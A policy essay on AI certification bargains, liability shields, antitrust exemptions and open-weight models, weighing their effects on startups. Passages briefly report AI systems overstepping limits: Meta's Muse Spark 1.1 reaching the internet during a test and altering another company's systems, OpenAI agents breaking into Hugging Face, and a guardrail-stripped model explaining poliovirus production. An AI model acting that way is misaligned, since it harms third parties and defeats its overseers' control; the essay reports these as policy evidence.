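The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned of a "regulatory moat" around the largest companies when it opposed California's AB 412. That bill would require developers to keep records of copyrighted material in their training data and would let copyright owners sue those who didn't. EFF pointed out that a two-person startup building an open-source chatbot would have the same duties as Google or Meta, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day per violation. Its reasoning about fixed costs could also apply to certification. But AB 412 is compulsory and offers developers no protection in return, so EFF's opposition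 to it does not show whether the group would oppose a voluntary certificate.

California's SB 1047 would also have imposed duties without offering legal protection. It would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms. In comments with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes open models, Mozilla (2024) raised concerns about the bill's effect on open-source developers. Governor Newsom vetoed it.

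An older complaint applies more directly to certification. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) presented a policy paper on the European Union's AI Act, written with EleutherAI, Hugging Face and others. The coalition feared that the act would treat open projects early in the supply chain as commercial products or finished systems. Certifying published weights would treat them the same way. In the example, the university would have to vouch for discharge instructions it had no part in writing.

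The largest joint statement of 2026 is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of July 24 signed by Hugging Face, Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, as well as Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies. They asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to invest in shared datasets, evaluation tools, and computing power for startups and researchers. They did not mention certification, IVOs or legal shields. The letter is also weak evidence of what unpaid developers want, because many of its signatories sell chips, cloud services or software built on cheap models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal in December, citing lower AI costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

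The case against these bargains on behalf of open-source developers is largely an inference from how certification works. The inference seems sound for the March 2025 draft and others like it, but lawmakers should not assume that the organizations have endorsed it.

### Exemptions, modifiers and certified deployments

The obvious remedy, exempting open-weight models, saves their developers money when a test is mandatory but does not help them when oversight is a voluntary condition of legal protection. An exempt developer keeps its ordinary liability while its certified competitors get protection. To help the exempt developer, a legislature would have to grant protection without inspection, and the public would get nothing in exchange.

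The federal government's voluntary review of frontier models has already produced a version of this problem. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that developers may submit a closed model for up to 30 days before release, but that the framework appears to leave out open weights. Some observers thought the omission would help companies catch up by giving them fewer obstacles. Others feared it would push customers toward closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan's sources gave no evidence that customers had switched, and the review was only days old. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, the day before Nolan's article, that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the review to open weights.

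A second remedy is to define when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill under which licensed IVOs would assess the largest developers, shows how hard this is to draft. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition leaves unclear whether a startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model must count the operations from the original run. If so, a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning could make the startup a frontier developer.

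The startup would not need an IVO, which is required only of developers with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending. But every frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model's capabilities and risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. Under the bill, releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write the criteria. Rules based on what a modifier had changed, such as the safeguards or the model's dangerous abilities, would spare most small developers.

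The third remedy is to certify deployments instead of weights. In the example, the verifier would examine the discharge software as the hospital runs it. This solves most of the practical problems, because the hospital knows which version it has, sees the errors, can install a correction, and can switch the software off if the software loses its certificate. The university has no obligations and can publish freely.

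However, the cost moves to the startup and its customers, which brings back the fixed-cost problem in the market for applications. If the startup sells to forty hospitals that each set up the software differently, it could not afford forty reviews and would need a verifier willing to certify one standard configuration. Certifying deployments also does not stop people who download a model to cause harm, since they will not apply for a certificate.

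### The case against a blanket exemption

Those people are the main reason some writers oppose exempting open weights from safety testing. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block it or take the model offline, but neither is possible once the weights are public. Even the signatories of the July letter acknowledged that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

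MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses a case from Meta to show what an exemption could lead to. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no sense in exempting it from the review that Muse Spark 1.1 would face. A blanket exemption would even give companies a reason to publish risky models, because they could avoid the review by publishing the weights.

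One reply is that testing open weights is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy responds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too. This is only partly convincing, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can monitor it and refuse a customer. A better answer is that the tester should remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do without them. An open-weight model might then fail where an otherwise identical closed model passed. Its developer would find it harder to enter the market, but the reason would be a real difference in risk.

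Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In a post for Anthropic in July 2026, he opposed a ban on open weights and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He noted that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. Anthropic sells closed models and could gain from limits on open ones, but this version of the rule would exempt the university in the example. It would require only testing before release, which a publisher of open weights can do as easily as any other developer. The difficulties with monitoring and updates arise when a certificate has to stay valid after release.

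Amodei and the July letter disagree about whether wide access makes the world safer. The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models that a closed developer might miss. Amodei thinks biology may favor the attacker, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. The letter's argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can often distribute a fix soon after they find a flaw. Neither side has shown that its answer holds for every kind of risk, which is a reason to test each model before deciding whom to exempt.

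### Chinese models and the reach of American law

The question matters more now that open-weight models are nearly as good as the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* recounts a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By October, the Manhattan Institute was describing Chinese labs as the global default for open weights.

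American bills formally cover these labs. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 applied to anyone whose model was in use in California, and the FRONTIER Act applies to developers in "interstate or foreign commerce". But a voluntary bargain only attracts developers that fear American lawsuits. A lab in Beijing with few assets in the United States has little to lose in an American court, much like Shavell's companies that cannot pay, so it would gain little from a certificate. It also might not want to show its records to an American verifier.

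The legal risk would then fall on the Americans who use its models. Under the March 2025 draft, a startup that built on Kimi K3 would have had to certify its own version, probably without Moonshot's help, or go without the defense.

Mandatory rules could reach further, but only through companies within American jurisdiction. MacCarthy argues that the government could order Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop offering a model that failed its safety assessment. He concedes that American law cannot easily reach developers and servers abroad, and proposes cooperation with China. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) likewise expects controls to work only at certain chokepoints once weights are public. Amodei doubts that restricting American businesses would reduce the danger much, because they are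 unlikely to plan attacks. He thinks effective testing would have to include China.

American developers of open weights could be at a disadvantage to both their Chinese competitors, who in practice don't face American courts, and closed American labs, which would find a certificate easier to keep. Customers who insisted on certified models would go to the closed labs, and those who cared mostly about price could stay with the Chinese developers.

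The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain that would lower the barrier for smaller developers. Leading American labs want an antitrust safe harbor, which would let them cooperate against security threats without breaking competition law. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, and each model would have to pass one independent risk evaluation before release. The developers being evaluated would be large labs that could afford it. Startups and hospitals could then build on an evaluated American model, although they would still be responsible for their own changes.

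## The charge that leading labs seek rules that protect them

In 2026, critics charged that the leading labs lobby for certain rules because those rules would protect them from lawsuits or competitors. Unlike the arguments so far, this charge concerns the labs' motives. It covers requests for two kinds of relief. Relief from liability would stop injured people from suing a developer, and relief from antitrust law would let competing developers make agreements that the law now forbids. Officials and commentators often failed to distinguish between the two, although the labs did not ask for both in the same way.

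### OpenAI and the Illinois shield

The liability dispute began in Illinois, where State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the developer of a frontier model would be liable for a "critical harm" only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power.

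In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on its test results before releasing the model. It could redact trade secrets, and no independent auditor would check the documents. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's rules for the most capable models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

This bargain would have required less oversight than most that offer legal relief in return. A company that spends $100 million on computing power can easily afford to write two documents, so the economists' argument about fixed costs hardly applies. But the shield would still have favored the largest developers, because only they would have qualified for it. If a smaller lab's model contributed to the same disaster, that lab would have faced ordinary liability. A startup that had built its product on a frontier model might have been the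 only defendant the victims could still sue.

OpenAI supported the bill, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified for it, arguing mainly that states should avoid inconsistent requirements and move toward a federal standard. A spokesperson praised "approaches like this" for reducing serious risks while keeping the technology available to businesses "small and big". Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that OpenAI's position was "pretty indefensible". Even Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that sweeping relief would remain in the final text.

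In May, Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate on OpenAI's behalf, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." In the testimony, published in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been "silent on the provision" about liability.

That account is hard to accept in full, although the April statements are consistent with it because they did not mention the shield. The shield was the bill's central provision, and a company that objected to it would normally have said so when it testified. According to Transformer, Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". It seems that OpenAI was at least willing to accept the protection in April, and that by May it no longer wanted to be seen asking for it.

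Both companies also endorsed SB 315, Illinois's audit bill. Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by July 6, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had previously opposed the law.

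### Amodei's request to coordinate

Anthropic's critics have focused on its requests for regulation. In June, Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how slowly politics responds to AI, in which he called for mandatory testing of advanced models and a federal power to block those that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, later called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he warned of long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China.

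The antitrust question arose in September, when Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a similar understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of its rivals.

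Only the second step needs legal relief. Any lab can slow down alone, but an agreement among competitors to do so may be illegal. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support".

He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab that slows down alone loses customers to labs that do not, which is an ordinary collective action problem. Companies can avoid that loss by holding back together, as a cartel does, whether their purpose is safety or profit.

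### What officials said the labs had asked for

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded on September 15 that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributes the charge to the administration.

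Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC on September 21 that the labs had spoken of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asked the government for a "liability shield". He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people", and said that the labs could slow down whenever they liked. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) traces the 10% figure to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave it as the upper limit of his own estimate for the next decade.

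The table compares the positions that the two companies had taken by the time Bessent spoke.

| Company | Relief from injury suits | Relief from antitrust law | New duties it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testified for SB 3444, then disavowed its shield in May | Chief executive Sam Altman responded favorably to Amodei's plan | Audits under SB 315; a stronger SB 53 |
| Anthropic | Opposed SB 3444 | Amodei sought permission for labs to coordinate a slowdown | Audits under SB 315; mandatory testing; embedded evaluators |

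Ferguson described the requests accurately, although "barriers to entry" was his own interpretation. Bessent's account fits the public record less well. Amodei's three steps include no protection from injury suits, and the remarks by Altman that Pringle quotes are about guardrails. Bessent may have had SB 3444 in mind, or he may have been describing the antitrust request loosely, since an antitrust exemption also protects labs from one kind of liability. But antitrust liability does not protect the people he seemed to be worried about. Even if labs had permission to coordinate a slowdown, a patient harmed by a medical chatbot could still sue its developer.

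### Would an antitrust exemption keep newcomers out?

Ferguson had a good economic reason to be wary of combining regulation with an agreement among leading companies to hold back. Such an agreement normally creates an opening for a newcomer that has not signed it, but the newcomer loses that opening if regulation makes entry expensive.

Amodei's plan would only partly close the market to newcomers. It applies to frontier companies, so a smaller lab could keep improving its models at full speed until it reached the frontier. It would then have to admit the evaluators and accept the same speed limit as the leaders. Newcomers could therefore catch up with the leaders more easily than before, but would find it hard to overtake them.

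Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. But Karpf also reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing labs, had welcomed Amodei's essay. They would have little reason to do so if the plan served only the leader. Their support could reflect a shared wish for safety, a shared interest in keeping other developers out, or both.

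How much an exemption would hinder newcomers depends on how wide it is. Letting labs share information about dangerous behavior in their models would do little to hinder newcomers, but letting labs agree on release dates could hinder them a lot. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a "broad" exemption, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a "narrow" one in the annual defense bill at one point earlier in 2026.

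The labs may not need an antitrust exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption. Many instead favored guidance from the enforcement agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A letter about one published plan would give the labs less room to do this than a statute would, because officials could see exactly what the labs planned to agree on. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also wanted safety talks to go ahead, although they called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

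### Teachout's objection

The law professor Zephyr Teachout also opposes these requests, but for a reason that has little to do with entry. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that immunity from collusion law, a special regulator for AI and the preemption of state laws are all meant to free the industry from the law that everyone else lives under. She suggests that companies might want this because technology investors became used to Section 230, the statute that has protected internet platforms from many lawsuits for thirty years, because experts in forecasting catastrophe often know little about law, and because immunity could be worth trillions of dollars.

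Teachout thinks that ordinary liability can prevent disasters because investors avoid products that may lead to ruinous lawsuits. Securities law requires a company to disclose such risks before it sells shares. If the disclosure deters investors, the company cannot afford to build the product. She also wants enforcement power to remain spread among many parties, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, so that an industry cannot escape enforcement by capturing one federal agency.

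Her objection would stand even if certification were free and every startup could get it, so lowering the cost of certificates or exempting small firms does not answer it. In her view, a bargain equally attractive to all developers would be worse, because more companies would escape ordinary law.

The argument about investors is the weakest part of Teachout's case. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, although Amodei had been warning publicly of catastrophic risks for years. Investors may have thought that the danger was small, or that no court would make the company pay for it. Teachout could reply that this is a reason to strengthen liability, and she does call for stronger rights to sue. But the fundraising suggests that existing law does not yet deter investors as she describes. She also treats "AI companies" as if they were all asking for the same thing. Anthropic opposed the Illinois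 shield, and both it and OpenAI endorsed a state audit law, which a company trying to escape state regulation would be unlikely to do.

### The labs' replies

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and had tried to put "prudence over profit". According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier.

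In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. None of these is a liability shield. He acknowledged "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for competitors to follow. The example is more powerful if the company leads, but its lead also speeds up the field. He added that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

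OpenAI has responded to the charge mostly by changing its positions. Altman told Fortune that it would be "insane" for companies and governments not to adjust, given the risks. When OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a spokesperson said that getting legislation right was an iterative process.

These statements are some evidence of sincerity, especially when the company has accepted a burden before any law required it, as Anthropic did with the evaluators. Karpf answers that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, however honest he is. He points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, while evaluators invited by a company have no such power behind them. That is an argument for stricter rules, and it would be strange to make it while also believing that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush its rivals.

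### Bootleggers and Baptists

The effect of a rule on entry does not depend on Amodei's motives, which are disputed. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 with the example of laws that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists make the public argument for the ban, and politicians can please both groups by voting for it.

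The bootleggers' support does not prove that the Baptists are wrong about drinking, and the bootleggers can profit even if the Baptists are sincere. Both groups may exist within one company, where a safety researcher and a sales director can favor the same bill for different reasons.

*Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article critical of Amodei, explicitly sets his motives aside. It compares his proposals to letting the makers of new drugs design the approval process for cheap generics, which they make so expensive that no generics appear. As the comparison suggests, the right question is whether the process he proposes would be that expensive for the companies it covers.

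One way to tell self-interested supporters of a rule from sincere ones is to look for a version that would satisfy only one group. A company that wanted to burden startups would want an audit law to cover them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, as did the Secure AI Project, a safety group. The bill covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would be a poor way to keep small companies out. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the opponents included the American Innovators Network, which is tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and other technology trade groups.

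OpenAI and Anthropic could still have had selfish reasons. Transformer inferred from their endorsements that the two labs did not expect compliance to be onerous, but this shows only that it would be easy for them. A rival that crosses the revenue threshold later may have to create procedures that they already have. The labs may also have preferred a mild law to a harsher one. However, industry opposition had removed a similar audit requirement from New York's RAISE Act. If the industry had seen audits as a barrier against newcomers, it would probably have tried to keep them.

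In Yandle's terms, SB 3444 had a bootlegger, OpenAI, but no Baptists to make a moral case for it. The Secure AI Project opposed the bill's liability shield and said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability, though an advocacy group's poll deserves some caution. With no moral argument behind the shield, OpenAI itself stopped supporting it within weeks, as Yandle's account would lead one to expect. The bargains most likely to pass are those that safety advocates also like, so lawmakers cannot rely on public outrage to expose the ones that hinder entry.

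### Why business groups opposed SB 813

Business groups opposed SB 813 both when it included a legal defense and when it did not. If exchanges of legal protection for oversight favor incumbents, one would expect incumbents to support them.

A company's opposition to a rule shows that any advantage it would gain from the rule is smaller than the cost, but not whether there is an advantage. For example, if a mandatory audit cost a large developer $10 million a year and brought it $4 million from customers of smaller rivals that could not afford the audit, the developer would lose $6 million overall. It would oppose the rule even though the rule keeps rivals out.

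This explanation works less well for a voluntary scheme, because a company that declines to join takes on no obligations. A large developer offered a valuable legal defense in March 2025 should have welcomed it or, at worst, ignored it. The groups must have expected the scheme to harm their members even if they stayed out.

In an August 25 letter to McNerney, the Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the latest amendments, which made clear that no company needed an audit. But it warned that courts would still treat an audit as relevant evidence, so companies might feel pressure to "obtain audits defensively". It asked for a clause stating that a company's decision not to have an audit could not by itself establish negligence. It also thought AI auditing was too immature for state approval, and preferred international standards to a Californian regime. These are mostly the objections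 of companies that want fewer and more uniform rules.

The worry about defensive audits applies to startups too, which could afford them less easily than most of the alliance's members.

Trade groups are an imperfect guide to what frontier developers want. The alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, but also Zoom, Shopify, Docusign and dozens of other companies that mostly sell ordinary software. A certificate would add to these companies' cost of offering AI features, and protection from legal claims over catastrophes would be of little value to them. OpenAI itself supported the verification clause of the federal FRONTIER Act. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also opposed new laws, but his company sells chips to AI developers and benefits from having more of them. He would have reason to oppose a barrier to entry even if the leading labs expected to gain from it, so his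 opposition isn't evidence that they don't.

The opposition to SB 813 is evidence against the claim that large technology companies designed the bill for themselves. It is much weaker evidence about who would have gained if the March 2025 draft had passed, because companies that had lobbied against the defense could still have bought a certificate afterward.

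## The case that certification can help smaller developers

The people who developed the theory behind SB 813 argued that government is too slow to write technical rules for AI, and that private verifiers competing for clients would do it better and more cheaply. They mostly had large developers in mind, but their reasoning supports four claims about small ones. Certification could spare a startup legal fees it cannot afford, prove the startup's quality to buyers who have never heard of it, supply safety expertise it cannot hire, and replace many states' rules with one set.

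### Licensed verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield, an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first circulated the idea in December 2019 and give a full account of it in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). In their model, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves the methods to licensed private regulators. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can switch to another, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government can suspend or revoke the license of any regulator that misses its targets, which is meant to stop them from competing by lowering safety standards.

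Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which developers of frontier models must hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff try to make a model misbehave. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. Each red-teaming company could choose its own methods, as long as they satisfied the experts.

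That scheme relies on compulsion. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which Dean Ball wrote while he was a fellow at Fathom, made it a voluntary exchange. A developer could opt into yearly audits by a licensed private verifier, and in return nobody could sue it in tort (the law of injuries to people and property) over a customer's misuse of its models. The developer would still be liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped during testing, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the government revoked a verifier's license, all of that verifier's clients would lose their protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. Ball wanted this rule to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier.

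Fathom then turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes certification as a voluntary "gold standard" seal, and legal protection as an extra reward that a state may add. Bills in Ohio, Minnesota and Virginia define verifiers in very similar words. Virginia's legislature approved only a study of the idea, which the governor signed into law in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026).

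### When a lawsuit costs as much as a certificate

The break-even calculation for certification assumed that a developer's legal costs rise in step with its sales, but some of those costs may not. A startup facing an injury suit needs lawyers, expert witnesses and months of its founders' time, and its defense may cost about as much as a large company's.

Let D be the yearly legal spending that a developer faces whatever its size and that certification would remove. The developer now gains from joining if

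r × l × q + D > F

so the break-even size falls to

(F − D) / (r × l)

The table uses the earlier illustrative figures, in which a certificate costs $5 million a year and removes half of a liability equal to 2% of sales. It also assumes that defending one lawsuit costs $2 million.

| Fixed legal costs avoided each year (D) | Equivalent number of lawsuits a year | Break-even sales |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $500 million |
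| $1 million | 0.5 | $400 million |
| $3 million | 1.5 | $200 million |
| $4.5 million | 2.25 | $50 million |
| More than $5 million | More than 2.5 | None; every developer gains |

A large enough D therefore reverses the economists' result. A saving of $4.5 million a year equals 9% of sales for a company with annual sales of $50 million, and about 0.02% for one with $20 billion.

But the middle column shows that this requires the $50 million company to avoid more than two full lawsuits every year. If it expected one every ten years, D would be $200,000 and the break-even size would fall only to $480 million. A company with 400 times the sales should also expect more lawsuits. If lawsuits rise in proportion to sales, l already includes their cost and D is zero, even if each lawsuit costs every defendant the same. The claim therefore depends on small companies facing nearly as many lawsuits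 as large ones.

Ball argues that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, which is a reason to doubt that lawsuits burden smaller developers more than large ones. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company's use of Manus injured someone, Ball expects that Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm. A startup that built on an open-weight model would have no wealthy supplier to attract the lawsuit if the model's developer was far away or had no money. Ball also cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, while legal fees and administration take the rest. This suggests that legal overhead is high, but not that it is higher for small defendants.

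Legal protection may be worth more to a startup than the average legal cost it removes. A 10% yearly chance of a $2 million legal bill costs $200,000 a year on average, but the bill would bankrupt a company with $1.5 million in the bank. Its founders might pay more than $200,000 a year to remove that risk. They would probably not pay $5 million, and insurance against legal costs would be cheaper if an insurer would sell it to them.

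Certification also has to keep the company out of court, or at least end the case early. The affirmative defense in the March 2025 draft of SB 813 might have done so, but the rebuttable presumption that replaced it would have saved less in legal fees, and California's signed law probably saves almost nothing. Even under Ball's safe harbor, a plaintiff could allege gross negligence, and the startup would have to pay lawyers to respond. Certification is therefore most likely to save small companies legal fees when it comes with the kind of protection that California's legislators rejected.

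### A seal for companies that nobody knows

A hospital choosing between a large lab's product and a startup's usually can't inspect either one, but the lab at least has a reputation. If the hospital can't tell careful startups from careless ones, it may avoid them all, and the careful ones gain no advantage from their care. A trustworthy certificate would solve this problem, and it would help companies with the least reputation most.

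Ball expected AI companies to care more about certification's effect on their reputation than about an ordinary government fine. Fathom told Ohio legislators that public schools and health care purchasers might prefer certified vendors, according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal. Fathom also compared the scheme to Underwriters Laboratories, the private organization whose mark appears on many electrical products.

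CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't price the risk of covering AI because they can't see which models a client runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist. A certificate could supply some of this information. If this made insurers more willing to cover AI, startups would gain more than large companies, which can often do without insurance and pay for accidents themselves.

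Whether certification helps a newcomer depends on who buyers were buying from before it existed. In an earlier example, a company bought a $5 million certificate to keep $6 million of profit from hospitals that were already its customers, and was worse off than before. If those hospitals had previously bought only from famous labs, the same certificate would have brought the company $6 million in new profit.

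Widespread certification can also harm companies that don't have it. Once most large developers are certified, a hospital may assume that an uncertified startup failed the test, when the startup simply couldn't afford to take it. This would leave a careful startup worse off than if there were no certification.

Legal protection could make the seal less informative. A careless developer expects more claims per dollar of sales, so protection is worth more to it. If expected liability is 4% of sales instead of 2%, the break-even size halves to $250 million. Protection would therefore especially attract risky developers, and buyers could trust the seal only if verifiers rejected them. The reputation argument is a good one for voluntary certification, but it is at least as strong without legal protection.

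### Borrowed expertise

A large lab employs people to decide which dangers to test for and how to test for them. Hadfield and Clark expect specialized verifiers to develop such methods and sell them to many clients. A startup could then pay a small share of the cost instead of building its own safety department. Ball thinks AI will lower the cost further by writing evaluations and monitoring compliance.

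Existing standards offer little of this help. Hadfield and Clark bought 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization for about $2,500, which even a startup could afford. But under the standard for managing AI systems, a business sets objectives such as fairness, assesses its effects on people, and works out the technical details itself. The committees that write such standards consist mostly of industry experts, and large companies can more easily spare staff to serve on them.

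China's standard for generative AI is far more specific. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing its model's output. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A newcomer can follow instructions like these without a research team, although Hadfield and Clark note that the effect of these instructions on cost and quality is unknown.

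However, verifiers mostly check other people's work. If a startup's model fails, the startup still needs engineers who can fix it. A verifier that fixed the model itself would later have to judge its own repair. Hadfield and Clark would give private regulators considerable freedom to make such fixes, and suggest that one might modify the software of the self-driving cars it oversees. In Connecticut's more conventional pilot, the IVO orders a correction and the developer has to make it. Under that arrangement, certification could save a startup the expense of designing tests, but the startup would still have to pay for the work needed to pass them.

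### One certificate for many states

Ball designed his private regulators to operate across state lines, so a developer would not need a separate review in each state. Fathom compares the idea to driver's licenses, which each state issues under its own rules and other states accept.

Hadfield and Clark use facial recognition as an example of how private regulation might work across countries. In their example, one private regulator audits the data a company used to train its system, and Canada and Japan accept its work. Another runs statistical tests on the finished system, and Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates all accept its work. The countries don't have to agree on a single standard, so a company that hires the second regulator can enter all three markets, though it may have to meet a different target in each.

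Recognition of this kind could save a startup a lot of money. Without it, if the first state's certificate cost $5 million and each additional state repeated only a fifth of the work, certification in ten states would cost $14 million.

States have so far copied one another's definitions without agreeing to accept one another's certificates. Text from the Ohio Legislature has the attorney general license verifiers, while an early version from the Virginia General Assembly gave that job to the state's information technology agency. An April 2026 version of Connecticut's SB 5 directed officials to recommend legislation on reciprocity with other states "where appropriate and advantageous" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

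Legal protection is harder to use across states than a test result, since protection under California law would not help a developer whose case fell under Ohio law. A certificate from one state also would not exempt the developer from another state's disclosure rules. Ball preferred a federal statute because it could set one legal standard for the whole country. Until Congress passes one or states recognize each other's certificates, each new state scheme gives a startup another option to consider and may raise its costs.

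### A handful of verifiers

All four claims assume that a small developer can find a verifier at a reasonable price. If only the handful of verifiers that Fathom described to the California Senate Judiciary Committee can qualify, they could charge more and choose their clients. A verifier has to learn how a new client's systems work before it can test them, so it would probably prefer one large lab that will return every few months to ten startups that may close within a year.

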